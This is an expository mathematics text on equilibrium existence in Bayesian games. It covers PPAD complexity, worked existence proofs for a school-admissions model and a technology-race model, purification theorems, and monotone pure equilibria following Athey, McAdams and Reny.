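None of these limit arguments gives an efficient method for finding an equilibrium, even in a finite game. The relevant complexity class, PPAD, contains search problems that we can reduce to following a path in a directed graph where every node has at most one edge in and one edge out. A path with a known starting point must end somewhere, so a solution exists, but the path may be exponentially long. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proves that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. Approximating Brouwer fixed points is also PPAD-complete, so an efficient general method for finding equilibria would give one for approximating fixed points too.

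Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an approximate equilibrium is still PPAD-complete when it must respect a game's symmetries, using the fact that Nash's 1951 map preserves symmetric profiles. Requiring asymmetry can make the problem harder. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) prove that in symmetric min-max problems, finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-complete, while finding a sufficiently accurate non-symmetric one is FNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any search problem whose solutions we can check quickly.

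The newest results for Bayesian games concern first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, prove that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete when bidders' values are correlated, even with only three possible bids. The complexity for independent private values remains open. Some symmetric cases are easier. Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions*, give an efficient algorithm for symmetric approximate equilibria when bidders' values are drawn independently from one distribution. Requiring pure strategies makes the general problem harder, because a pure equilibrium may not exist. According to *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, deciding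 whether a Bayesian game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard even for symmetric two-player games.

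## Two published existence proofs, step by step

One way to prove that a particular model has an equilibrium is to check that it satisfies the hypotheses of a published existence theorem, as in the school admissions model. Another is to build a correspondence suited to the model and apply the Fan–Glicksberg theorem to it, as in the technology race model.

### School choice with short lists

*Constrained school choice with incomplete information* (Gimbert, Mathieu and Mauras, 2021) studies admissions systems that limit how many schools a student may apply to. In the French system, Parcoursup, more than 900,000 students each submit a shortlist of 20 wishes. A student who lists only the most popular schools may get no place, so she has to guess how she compares with applicants she knows nothing about.

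In the model, student $i$'s type $t_i$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that describes her tastes and qualifications. A place at school $j$ is worth $v_j(t_i)$ to her, and the school gives her the score $s_j(t_i)$. Her action is a ranked list of at most $\ell$ schools. A clearinghouse then runs Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance algorithm. Each student applies to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-scoring applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the others, who apply to the next schools on their lists. This continues until no rejected student has a school left on her list. A student without a place gets a payoff of 0.

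In one example, two students compete for two schools with one place each, and each student may apply to only one school. A student's type is a number $x$, uniform on $[0,1]$ and independent of the other's. She values school 1 at $b + x$ and school 2 at $b + 1 - x$. School 1 gives her the score $1 - x$ and school 2 gives her $x$, so each school prefers the student who values it less.

Suppose the other student applies to the school he prefers. A student with $x > 1/2$ who applies to school 1 loses the place only if his type is between 1/2 and $x$, so she gets $(b+x)(3/2 - x)$ on average. School 2 would certainly accept her, which gives her $b + 1 - x$. Her gain from choosing school 1 is therefore $(x - 1/2)(2 - b - x)$, which is nonnegative for all these types exactly when $b \le 1$. The same holds for $x < 1/2$ with the schools exchanged, so applying to the preferred school is a symmetric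 equilibrium strategy when $b \le 1$. A similar calculation shows that applying to the school with the better chance is a symmetric equilibrium strategy when $b \ge 1$. At $b = 1$ both are equilibria, with average payoffs of 31/24 and 11/12 respectively, and Gimbert and colleagues find a continuum of others.

### Checking the hypotheses

Their Theorem 4.1 states that every game of this kind has a symmetric equilibrium. The one-paragraph proof applies Milgrom and Weber's theorem from *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, which requires equicontinuous payoffs and absolute continuity of information.

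The first condition holds because there are finitely many lists. It allows payoffs to jump when types change, as they may when a tiny difference in scores decides who gets the last place.

The second condition needs slightly more work because students' types are not independent. The model draws them without replacement from a distribution $\mu$, so no two students have the same type. The proof treats this as drawing $n$ types independently and conditioning on their being distinct. If $q$ is the probability that $n$ independent draws are distinct, the prior is

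$$p(dt) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{t_1, \dots, t_n \text{ all distinct}\}}{q}\; \mu(dt_1) \cdots \mu(dt_n).$$

So the prior has a density with respect to a product measure, provided $q > 0$. If no single type has positive probability under $\mu$, then $q = 1$ and the types are independent.

When some types are more likely than others, "without replacement" is ambiguous. Suppose $\mu$ gives type $a$ probability 1/2 and types $b$ and $c$ probability 1/4 each, and there are two students. If we draw student 1's type first and then student 2's from the remaining types, student 1 has type $a$ with probability 1/2 and student 2 has it with probability 1/3, so the game is not symmetric. If we instead draw both types independently from $\mu$ and condition on their being distinct, each student has type $a$ with probability 2/5. The payoff formula in the paper uses conditioning, so the theorem covers that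 version.

The figure 2/5 also shows that the students' marginal distribution need not be $\mu$. Absolute continuity is defined with respect to the product of the marginals, but a density with respect to any product measure is enough. A prior with such a density also has one with respect to the product of its own marginals, because types with zero marginal density have probability zero under the prior.

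### The step left to a citation

Milgrom and Weber prove that an equilibrium exists, but not that a symmetric one does. For that, Gimbert and colleagues say only that the proof needs "a small modification of the best response correspondence", and they cite Cheng and colleagues. The modification is to replace the correspondence on profiles with the map $B$, and then apply Fan–Glicksberg as in the general theorem for symmetric games. The two conditions make expected payoffs continuous. Payoffs are still linear in a student's own strategy because the $q$ that the payoff formula divides by does not depend on anyone's strategy. Some $s^*$ therefore belongs to $B(s^*)$, so student 1 cannot gain by deviating when everyone else uses $s^*$. By symmetry, neither can any other student.

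The last step works because deferred acceptance uses students' lists and scores but not their names, and because schools break ties uniformly at random. If schools broke ties alphabetically, two students with equal scores would face different problems, and a best response for one might not be a best response for the other.

If $\mu$ has finite support, we can also get symmetry by treating each type as a player who chooses a list and receives the expected payoff of a student with that type. By Nash's theorem, this game has an equilibrium, which specifies what every type does and is therefore a single strategy for all students. No two students share a type, so a student who deviates never faces an opponent of her own type, and the strategy is a symmetric equilibrium of the original game. If types were drawn with replacement, this equivalence would fail, because changing what a type does would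 also change the behavior of any opponent with that type.

The jumps in payoffs matter again if we approximate a continuous $\mu$ by finite distributions. Gimbert and colleagues prove that limits of symmetric equilibria are then symmetric equilibria under the added assumptions that no type has positive probability, scores and values are continuous at almost every type, and ties in scores have probability zero.

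### A race with delayed news

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, needed their own correspondence because private information in their game arises during play. Two firms advance a technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and stopping is irreversible. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, but only while at least one firm is advancing. The disaster's hazard rate at date $t$, $\lambda(t)$, never falls as the technology advances. The motivating case is AI development, where the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too.

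When a firm stops, its rival learns this only after a random delay, exponentially distributed with mean $1/\omega$. A firm that has heard nothing therefore does not know whether its rival is still racing. When the news arrives, it does not reveal when the rival stopped.

Suppose a firm knows that its rival stopped at technology $c$. If the firm continues for another instant, its future profits grow at the proportional rate $\partial \log \pi(y,c)/\partial y$, where $\pi(y,c)$ is its profit with technology $y$, but it risks losing them all at hazard rate $\lambda(y)$. It should stop at $\chi(c)$, the first date $y \ge c$ when the growth rate no longer exceeds the hazard rate, or immediately if that date has passed. The model assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from advancing, so $\chi(c)$ never falls as $c$ rises. Let $\tau$ be the first date at which $\chi(\tau)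 = \tau$, and suppose it is finite. A firm that receives news after $\tau$ stops at once.

For example, take one of the profit functions in the paper,

$$\log \pi(y,c) = 2\psi(y) - \psi(c) + \tfrac12 \psi(y)\psi(c), \qquad \psi(t) = 1 - e^{-t},$$

with constant hazard 1. Then $\chi(0) \approx 0.69$, $\chi(0.5) \approx 0.79$ and $\tau \approx 0.82$.

### The two strategy objects

A strategy in the reduced game is a pair $(G,K)$. $G$ is a probability distribution over stopping dates if no news arrives. It may give positive probability to $\infty$, which means never stopping. The set $\mathcal{G}$ of these distributions is convex, and it is compact because including $\infty$ makes the set of dates compact.

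The second part, $K$, is the rule for responding to news. If news arrives at date $a$, the rival stopped at some $c \le a$, so the best response lies between $a$ and $\chi(a)$. We can write any date in this interval as $(1-\theta)a + \theta\chi(a)$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. For each $a$, $K$ gives a probability distribution over $\theta$.

To define convergence of these rules, Fudenberg and Koh combine $K$ with a uniform distribution of $a$ on $[0,\tau]$. The resulting joint distribution of $a$ and $\theta$ has a fixed first marginal, just like a distributional strategy, with the news date as the type and $\theta$ as the action. The set $\mathcal{K}$ of response rules is therefore compact and convex, once we identify rules that agree at almost every date. The uniform distribution is only a reference. The game has no fixed type distribution, because the actual distribution of news dates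 depends on when the rival stops. The reference works because the random delay gives news dates a density, so the probability that news arrives in any given set of dates with length zero is zero.

Suppose a firm plans to stop at $x$ and its rival plans to stop at an earlier date $y$. If $U(x,y)$ is the firm's payoff from the actual stopping dates, its expected payoff is

$$e^{-\omega(x-y)}\,U(x,y) + \int_y^x \left[\int_0^1 U\bigl((1-\theta)a + \theta\chi(a),\, y\bigr)\, K(d\theta \mid a)\right] \omega e^{-\omega(a-y)}\, da.$$

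The first term covers the case in which no news arrives before $x$. As $y$ approaches $x$, the chance that news arrives in between vanishes, so the payoff tends to $U(x,x)$. If news were instantaneous, the payoff would jump at $y=x$. In the example, if the rival stopped just before 0.5, a firm that had planned to stop at 0.5 would respond by continuing to about 0.79, but if both stopped together at 0.5, both would stay there. The delay in news removes this discontinuity and makes expected payoffs jointly continuous in $x$, $G$ and $K$.

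### The four properties in Lemma 17

Lemma 17 applies Fan–Glicksberg to a correspondence on $\mathcal{G} \times \mathcal{K}$. It sends $(G,K)$ to all pairs $(G',K')$ such that

- $G'$ puts probability 1 on the best stopping dates for a firm that responds to news according to $K$ and whose rival uses $(G,K)$;
- $K'$ responds optimally to the beliefs implied by $G$, at almost every date when news can arrive.

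This differs slightly from $B$ because it optimizes each part of a strategy separately. In some games, a player can gain by changing both parts together even if neither change helps alone. That cannot happen here because what a firm learns from news does not depend on when it had planned to stop, so the optimal response rule is the same for every planned date.

The proof checks four properties.

1. Best replies exist. For stopping dates, this follows from continuity and compactness. For responses, a measurable selection theorem lets us choose an optimal $\theta$ for each news date so that the choices form a measurable rule.
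2. The values are convex. Both conditions require probability 1 on a fixed set of optimal choices, and mixtures preserve this.
3. The values are compact, because they are closed subsets of compact sets.
4. The graph is closed. For stopping dates, $G'$ is a best reply exactly when its average payoff is at least the maximum payoff. Both sides of this inequality are continuous, so it survives limits.

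For response rules, closing the graph takes more work, because beliefs after news may be undefined.

### The optimality gap

If the rival stops at $y$, news arrives at $a$ with density $\omega e^{-\omega(a-y)}$. By Bayes' rule, a firm that receives news at $a$ assigns the rival's stopping date the distribution

$$\nu_a(dy) = \frac{e^{\omega y}\, G(dy)}{N_G(a)} \quad \text{on } [0,a], \qquad N_G(a) = \int_{[0,a]} e^{\omega y}\, G(dy).$$

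When $N_G(a) = 0$, the rival never stops by date $a$, so news at $a$ is impossible and $\nu_a$ is undefined.

Such dates can appear in a limit. In the numerical example, let the rival stop at $\tau$ with probability $1 - 1/m$ and otherwise stop at 0 if $m$ is odd and at 0.5 if $m$ is even. A firm that receives news at 0.6 should stop at about 0.69 for odd $m$ and 0.79 for even $m$. These responses do not converge as $m$ grows, and in the limit the firm cannot receive news at 0.6.

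Lemma 17 handles this with a single number that measures how far a rule $K'$ is from optimal. Let $w(y; a, \nu_a)$ be the expected payoff from stopping at $y$ after news at $a$. The optimality gap is

$$\Gamma(G,K') = \int_0^\tau \min\{N_G(a), 1\} \left[\max_y w(y;a,\nu_a) - \int_0^1 w\bigl((1-\theta)a + \theta\chi(a);\, a, \nu_a\bigr) K'(d\theta \mid a)\right] e^{-a}\, da,$$

where the integrand is zero if $N_G(a) = 0$. The bracket is the loss from using $K'$ after news at $a$, so the gap is never negative. It is zero exactly when $K'$ is a best reply to $G$.

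The factor $\min\{N_G(a),1\}$ keeps the gap continuous even where beliefs are discontinuous. Payoffs are bounded, so the weighted loss tends to zero as $N_G(a)$ does, however much the beliefs oscillate. Using $N_G(a)$ itself as the weight would also work, because multiplying by it cancels the division in Bayes' rule and leaves an ordinary integral over $G$, which is zero when the news is impossible. In effect, the proof replaces interim losses with losses weighted by how likely the news is, much as ex ante payoffs average interim payoffs over types.

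To show that the graph is closed, suppose $G_m \to G$ and $K_m \to K$, with each $K_m$ a best reply to $G_m$. Then $\Gamma(G_m, K_m) = 0$ for every $m$. Replacing $G_m$ by $G$ changes the gap by an amount that tends to zero, because the weighted payoffs converge at almost every $a$, uniformly in $\theta$. So $\Gamma(G, K_m) \to 0$. With $G$ fixed, the gap is an average of a function that is continuous except at the countably many dates to which $G$ assigns positive probability, so $\Gamma(G, K_m) \to \Gamma(G, K)$. Therefore $\Gamma(G, K) = 0$, and $K$ is a best reply to $G$.

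### From the fixed point to an equilibrium of the race

If both firms use the fixed point $(G^*, K^*)$, neither can gain by choosing a different strategy at the start. But Fudenberg and Koh want a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each firm also acts optimally after every history, including those that should never occur. The fixed point doesn't restrict how a firm responds to news that should never arrive. In the example, if $G^*$ never stops before 0.5, then under $K^*$ a firm that receives news at 0.3 might stop at once, even though it would do better to continue until at least 0.69 whatever it believed about its rival.

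The proof therefore changes these responses. A firm that receives impossible news at $a$ believes that its rival has only just stopped, and continues until $\chi(a)$, the latest date that any belief could justify (about 0.76 for $a = 0.3$). A firm that has stopped always loses when its rival continues for longer, so the change can only make an unexpectedly early stop less attractive, and the stopping dates in $G^*$ remain optimal. At the remaining exceptional news dates, which have total length zero, the proof substitutes an optimal response without changing expected payoffs.

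The last step is to check that a firm that has heard nothing by date $t$ still wants to follow its plan. Its payoff at the start equals a constant plus a positive multiple of its expected payoff from $t$ onward, so the same remaining stopping dates maximize both. After the last date at which the rival might stop, the firm knows that the rival has stopped, so it only has to solve its own stopping problem. A symmetric equilibrium therefore exists for every $\omega > 0$.

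The theorem does not imply that the firms ever stop, because racing forever is an equilibrium if news is slow enough. A separate argument shows that, under an additional condition on profits and hazards, both firms stop in every equilibrium if news is fast enough, and that their average delay after $\tau$ is at most a multiple of $1/\omega$.

Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which each firm may be a type that never stops, but they construct its equilibria directly. Suppose rational firms stop at date 0. A rational firm could instead wait for news that its rival has stopped. Waiting is better if the rival never stops, but otherwise it only prolongs the risk, so comparing the two payoffs gives a threshold for the probability that the rival is rational. With the parameters in their figures and an average delay of 2, the threshold is about 9%. Below it, no firm stops in any equilibrium.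 Between about 9% and 17%, immediate stopping by rational firms and racing forever are both equilibria.

### Routine and particular steps

Convexity is routine in both proofs because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities a player chooses. Compactness is nearly routine because both proofs use joint distributions with a fixed marginal. Continuity needs a different argument in each game. In the school model, the prior has a density after conditioning on distinct types, and in the race, the random delay gives news dates a density. When news is instantaneous, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium by designating one firm to stop first instead of using this fixed-point argument. This proves existence but treats the firms differently.

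The two proofs also establish different kinds of equilibrium. The school theorem concerns ex ante payoffs, so it can ignore types of probability zero, because a student's list cannot create a type that the prior rules out. In the race, a firm that stops early can produce news that was supposed to be impossible, and its rival's response to that news affects whether stopping early is worthwhile. The second proof therefore continues after finding a fixed point.

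## Pure and monotone equilibria

The existence theorem for infinitely many types gives an equilibrium in behavioral strategies, so some types may have to randomize. The proof does not work on the set of pure strategies. That set is not convex, because the average of two different pure strategies is a randomized one, and it is not compact in the narrow topology, because the digit strategies converge to a coin toss. Some games, such as the job game with two possible costs, have no symmetric pure equilibrium.

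If the costs are uniform on $[0,1]$ instead, the job game becomes the lamp game, which has a symmetric pure equilibrium. Two general ways to obtain such equilibria are to remove the randomness from a mixed equilibrium, or to restrict the players to monotone strategies and look for a fixed point among those.

### Using the type as a coin

We can turn a mixed strategy into a pure one if each player also sees a private random number $x$, uniform on $[0,1]$, that is independent of everything else and does not affect payoffs. We count $x$ as part of her type and let her action depend on it. In the two-cost job game, for example, a high-cost player would act when $x < 0.2$.

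Purification theorems show that a player's type can often supply the randomness that a mixed strategy needs. Radner and Rosenthal's 1982 paper, *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, proves that a game with finitely many players and actions has a pure equilibrium if each player's private observation is atomless (no single value has positive probability) and independent of the other players' observations and payoffs.

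Suppose that types are independent and that each player's payoff depends on all the actions but only on her own type. If player $j$ uses $\sigma_j$, the other players care only about the overall probability of each of her actions,

$$\gamma_j(a) = \int \sigma_j(a \mid t_j)\, p_j(dt_j).$$

Starting from an equilibrium $\sigma$, we replace each $\sigma_j$ by a pure strategy $s_j$ such that

1. each action has the same overall probability under $s_j$ as under $\sigma_j$;
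2. almost every type plays an action to which $\sigma_j$ gave positive probability at that type.

By property 1, everyone else faces the same decision problem as before. By property 2, almost every type still chooses an optimal action, because every action a type mixes over in equilibrium is optimal. The pure profile is therefore an equilibrium with the same payoffs. If $\sigma$ is symmetric, we can use the same replacement for every player, so the pure equilibrium is symmetric too.

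Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, obtain $s_j$ from a theorem of 1951 that rests on Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Lyapunov's theorem states that if $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$ are finite atomless measures, the vectors $(\mu_1(E), \dots, \mu_m(E))$ form a compact convex set as $E$ ranges over all measurable sets. With two actions, 0 and 1, the rest of the proof is short. Let $f(t)$ be the probability that type $t$ plays 1. Then for each $k$,

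$$\int f\, d\mu_k = \int_0^1 \mu_k(\{t : f(t) > \alpha\})\, d\alpha.$$

The vector of integrals on the left is an average of vectors in Lyapunov's set, so it belongs to the set. Hence a single set $E$ satisfies $\mu_k(E) = \int f\, d\mu_k$ for every $k$, and the pure strategy plays 1 on $E$ and 0 elsewhere. Taking $\mu_1$ to be the type distribution gives property 1. For property 2, let $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ be the restrictions of the type distribution to $\{f = 0\}$ and $\{f = 1\}$. Then $E$ contains almost none of the first set and almost all of the second.

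The two properties do not preserve payoffs for strategies that are not optimal. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a single player with a uniform type gets 1 if she plays 0 when her type is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If she chooses between actions 0 and 1 by tossing a fair coin at every type, her expected payoff is 1/4. Playing 1 below 1/2 and 0 above has both properties, but her payoff is 0. Khan and colleagues solve this by adding measures that record payoffs, so that every mixed profile has a pure counterpart with the same payoffs.

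The pure-strategy theorem in Milgrom and Weber's *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* allows types to be correlated through a common state with finitely many values, such as high or low demand, as long as they are independent given the state. Payoffs may also depend on the state. The pure strategy must now match the action probabilities in each state separately, which still involves only finitely many measures.

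### When purification fails

With other kinds of correlation, a pure strategy might have to match infinitely many measures, in which case Lyapunov's theorem no longer applies. Radner and Rosenthal gave an example based on matching pennies, which Athey (2001) describes in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*. The pair of types is uniform on the triangle $0 \le t_1 \le t_2 \le 1$ and does not affect payoffs. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If the choices match, player 2 pays player 1 one dollar, and otherwise nobody pays.

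It is an equilibrium for both players to toss fair coins. Either player can make the expected payment 1/2 by tossing a coin, so it is 1/2 in every equilibrium. Suppose that player 1 uses a pure strategy in some equilibrium. Given $t_2$, player 1's type is uniform on $[0, t_2]$. If player 1 played one action on more than half of this interval, player 2 could choose the other action at $t_2$ and match less than half the time. If this were possible with positive probability, player 2 could do so at those $t_2$, toss a coin elsewhere, and pay less than 1/2 on average. So player 1 must play 1 on half of $[0, t_2]$ for almost every $t_2$, and therefore on half of every set of types. As the digit example showed, no pure strategy can do this.

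Independent types do not guarantee a pure equilibrium either if payoffs depend on other players' types. Let the two types be independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and let player 2 pay two dollars if the actions match and $t_1 \le t_2$. For every pair of strategies, the expected payment is the same as in the triangle game, so there is no pure equilibrium. Assigning the two roles at random turns either game into a symmetric game without a pure equilibrium.

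Infinite action sets cause a similar difficulty. Athey reports that Khan and Sun proved that pure equilibria exist for countably infinite action sets if types are independent and payoffs are continuous, but this result does not extend to uncountable action sets. For example, suppose that a player's type $t$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and that she plays $t$ or $-t$ with equal probability. Her action is then uniform on $[-1,1]$. A pure strategy with property 2 plays $t$ on some set $E$ of types and $-t$ elsewhere. For property 1, $E$ would have to contain half of every set of types, which is impossible. In *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria*, Khan, Rath and Sun (1999) constructed a two-player game that has no pure equilibrium, although it meets every hypothesis of the existence theorems then known except the one on action sets.

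A pure strategy can approximate the mixture of $t$ and $-t$ by alternating between them on very short intervals of types. Milgrom and Weber's paper also has a theorem on approximate equilibria in pure strategies.

*Purification of measure-valued maps* (Loeb and Sun, 2006) recovers exact purification for compact action sets by using a Loeb space as the type space. A Loeb space is an ordinary probability space built from infinitesimals. For example, let $N$ be an infinitely large even integer, in the sense of nonstandard analysis, and let the types be the equally likely points $1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$. Each point is infinitely close to a real number $t$. Let the odd-numbered points play $t$ and the even-numbered ones $-t$. The odd-numbered points make up half of every set of types definable by $t$ alone, so whether a point is odd- or even-numbered in effect serves as the private random number $x$,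 and this pure strategy has the required distribution.

### Monotone strategies as lists of jump points

A purified strategy can be as irregular as a digit strategy, but economists usually want to know whether strategies are monotone, for example whether firms with higher costs charge higher prices. Athey proved, without starting from a mixed equilibrium, that some games have equilibria in nondecreasing pure strategies. In her model, types are real numbers with a bounded joint density. They may be correlated, and payoffs may depend on every player's type.

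Suppose first that there are finitely many actions $A_0 < A_1 < \cdots < A_M$. A nondecreasing strategy is then a step function, so we can describe it by the vector of types $x_1 \le \cdots \le x_M$ at which it jumps. It plays $A_m$ between $x_m$ and $x_{m+1}$, where $x_0$ and $x_{M+1}$ are the lowest and highest types. Its action at a jump point does not matter, because these points have probability zero. The set of all such vectors is a compact convex subset of $\mathbb{R}^M$, so Kakutani's original theorem is enough. Averaging two vectors averages their jump points and introduces no randomization. For example, averaging a strategy that jumps at 0.3 with one that jumps at 0.7 gives a strategy that jumps at 0.5.

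The remaining problem is to show that the best responses form a convex set of vectors. Let $V(a,t)$ be a player's interim payoff from action $a$ at type $t$ when the others use given nondecreasing strategies. Athey's single-crossing condition requires that for $a' > a$ and $t' > t$,

$$V(a',t) \ge V(a,t) \;\Longrightarrow\; V(a',t') \ge V(a,t'),$$

and that the same holds with strict inequalities. So if one type prefers the higher of two actions, all higher types do too.

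Now suppose that $a$ is optimal at $t$ and a lower action $b$ is optimal at a higher type $t'$. Then both actions are optimal at both types:

- $a$ is optimal at $t'$, because $V(a,t) \ge V(b,t)$ implies $V(a,t') \ge V(b,t')$;
- $b$ is optimal at $t$, because otherwise $V(a,t) > V(b,t)$, which would imply $V(a,t') > V(b,t')$.

The first fact implies that the largest optimal action never falls as the type rises, so a nondecreasing best response exists. The two facts together give convexity. Suppose there are three actions, 0, 1 and 2, and the vectors $x = (0.2, 0.4)$ and $y = (0.6, 0.8)$ are both best responses. Their average is $z = (0.4, 0.6)$. Cutting the type interval into fifths, we get

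```
 type, by fifths    1  2  3  4  5
 x                  0  1  2  2  2
 y                  0  0  0  1  2
 z                  0  0  1  2  2
```

Outside the third column, $z$ always agrees with $x$ or $y$, so its actions are optimal. In the third column, $z$ plays 1, while $x$ plays 2 and $y$ plays 0. Action 1 is optimal in the second column, where $x$ plays it, and the lower action 0 is optimal in the third, so by the first fact action 1 is also optimal in the third. Without single crossing, action 1 might not be optimal there, and in that case the set of best-response vectors would not be convex.

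The general proof is the same. If $z$ plays $A_m$ at a type $t$ where neither $x$ nor $y$ does, then one of $x$ and $y$ plays a higher action at $t$ and the other a lower one. At least one of them plays $A_m$ on some other interval. $A_m$ is then optimal at $t$ by the first fact if that interval is below $t$, and by the second if it is above $t$.

Because the types have a density, payoffs change continuously as opponents' jump points move, so the best-response correspondence has a closed graph. Kakutani's theorem then gives a nondecreasing pure equilibrium. Athey applied the theorem to full strategy profiles, but in a symmetric game we can apply it to $B$ to obtain a symmetric equilibrium.

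### The job game with uniform costs

With independent costs uniform on $[0,1]$, the job game satisfies the single-crossing condition if we count waiting as the higher action. If the other player acts with overall probability $q$, the advantage of waiting at cost $t$ is $t - (1 - q)$, which rises with $t$ and crosses zero once. The best response therefore jumps from acting to waiting at $t = 1 - q$, and this jump point is the cutoff from the lamp game. If the other player uses cutoff $c$, then $q = c$, so $B(c) = \{1 - c\}$. Brouwer's theorem in one dimension is enough to show that a fixed point exists, and solving $c = 1 - c$ gives $c = 1/2$.

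Correlation can break the single-crossing condition. Suppose both players have the same cost $t$ and know it. If the other player acts at costs below $c$, the advantage of waiting is $t$ when $t < c$ and $t - 1$ when $t > c$, so the best response is to wait below $c$ and act above it. This version has no symmetric pure equilibrium, because at every cost strictly between 0 and 1 each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Its symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one described earlier. The triangle game also violates single crossing, because player 2 prefers a nonincreasing strategy when player 1 uses a nondecreasing one.

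Athey gives conditions on the game itself that imply single crossing. Under one set of conditions, a higher action must become more attractive when any type or any opponent's action rises, and the types must be affiliated, which roughly means that a high value of one makes high values of the others more likely. A multiplicative version of these conditions covers many pricing games in which a firm's profit is its margin times its demand.

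### From finitely many actions to a continuum

If the actions form an interval and payoffs are continuous in actions, Athey takes finer and finer grids of actions and finds an equilibrium in nondecreasing strategies on each. By Helly's selection theorem, every bounded sequence of nondecreasing functions on an interval has a subsequence that converges at each point to a nondecreasing function. A subsequence of the grid equilibria therefore converges to a nondecreasing pure strategy for each player.

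The limit is also an equilibrium, because when every player's action converges at every type, expected payoffs converge too, and the earlier argument for finite approximations applies. This holds even if the players share a signal, because strategies that converge type by type cannot oscillate like the digit strategies. Khan and Sun's examples with uncountable action sets violate single crossing, so they do not contradict the theorem.

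### From convex to contractible sets

Athey's proof assumes that types and actions lie on a line. In 2003, David McAdams extended her result to types and actions with several coordinates, such as a bidder's values and bids for several units of a good. Two types may then be unordered because each is higher in a different coordinate. According to Reny, McAdams used Glicksberg's theorem where Athey used Kakutani's, and nearly all the work in both papers is in proving that sets of monotone best responses are convex.

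Reny avoided that work with a different fixed-point theorem, a corollary of the Eilenberg–Montgomery theorem:

> Let $X$ be a compact metric space that is an absolute retract, and let $F$ be a correspondence from $X$ to $X$ with nonempty contractible values and a closed graph. Then some $x^*$ in $X$ satisfies $x^* \in F(x^*)$.

A set is contractible if we can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving the set. Every nonempty convex set is contractible, and so is a plus sign, which is not convex. A space $X$ is an absolute retract if, whenever it is a closed subset of a larger metric space, some continuous map from the larger space to $X$ fixes every point of $X$. Kakutani used a map of this kind to extend his theorem from a simplex to any compact convex set.

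The proof that best responses form a contractible set takes only a few lines. Let types be uniform on $[0,1]$, let actions be numbers, and let $\bar s$ be the largest monotone best response. For any other monotone best response $s$ and any $\tau$ between 0 and 1, define

$$h_\tau(t) = \begin{cases} s(t) & \text{if } t < 1 - \tau, \\ \bar s(t) & \text{if } t \ge 1 - \tau. \end{cases}$$

As $\tau$ rises from 0 to 1, $h_\tau$ changes from $s$ into $\bar s$. Each $h_\tau$ is a best response because almost every type plays an optimal action. It is monotone because it switches from the smaller function to the larger one as the type increases. It also changes continuously in $\tau$ when the distance between strategies is the average difference in their actions, since no single type has positive probability.

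Reny gives a small example in which the set of monotone strategies is not homeomorphic to any convex set. The actions are the points $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ in the plane, and one action is higher than another if neither coordinate is smaller. The first three are unordered, and $(1,1)$ is above them all. With types in $[0,1]$, a monotone strategy must start at one of the first three and jump to $(1,1)$ at some type, or always play $(1,1)$. The set of these strategies looks like three segments that meet at one end. Neither Kakutani's theorem nor Glicksberg's applies directly to this set, but it is an absolute retract.

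In full, Reny's conditions are that

- each player's types have a measurable partial order and an atomless distribution, and there is a countable set of types such that every set of positive probability contains two types with a member of the countable set between them;
- each action set is a compact metric space with a closed partial order, any two actions have a least upper bound, and either the set and its order are convex (in a locally convex space) or small sets of actions have least upper bounds close to them;
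- payoffs are bounded, jointly measurable, and continuous in actions.

Under these conditions, a monotone pure equilibrium exists if, whenever the other players use monotone pure strategies, each player has a monotone best response and the least upper bound of any two such responses is also a best response. For symmetric games, Reny requires this only when all the other players use the same monotone strategy, and obtains a symmetric monotone equilibrium. The proof applies the fixed-point theorem to $B$ on the set of one player's monotone strategies. The printed statement of the theorem omits the words "best replies", but the proof uses them.

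When actions are numbers, the weak half of Athey's single-crossing condition is enough. That half gives the first of the two facts above, and only the convexity proof needs the second. Reny's conditions do not require the prior to have a density either. For example, two players who see the same uniform signal satisfy his conditions on types, because monotone strategies cannot depend on ever finer digits of the signal.

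Being free to choose the order on types can also matter. In an auction of two units where both winners pay the same price, a risk-averse bidder who values the first unit more may lower her bid for the second, to keep down the price of the first. Single crossing then fails for the usual coordinate-by-coordinate order, and McAdams found an example with no monotone equilibrium in that order. Reny counts a type $t'$ as higher than $t$ only if

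$$t_1' \ge t_1 \quad\text{and}\quad t_2' - t_2 \ge \alpha\,(t_1' - t_1),$$

where $\alpha$ increases with the bidder's risk aversion. With finitely many possible bids, the game satisfies his conditions under this order, so it has a monotone pure equilibrium.

### Continuous strategies and uniqueness

If payoffs are strongly concave in a player's own action, she has only one best action at each type, so $B$ is an ordinary function and every equilibrium is pure. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (Su and Xu, 2026) uses Banach's fixed-point theorem to prove existence and uniqueness together. By that theorem, a map from a complete metric space to itself has exactly one fixed point if there is a constant $c < 1$ such that the map shrinks every distance to at most $c$ times its original size. The theorem requires neither compactness nor convexity.

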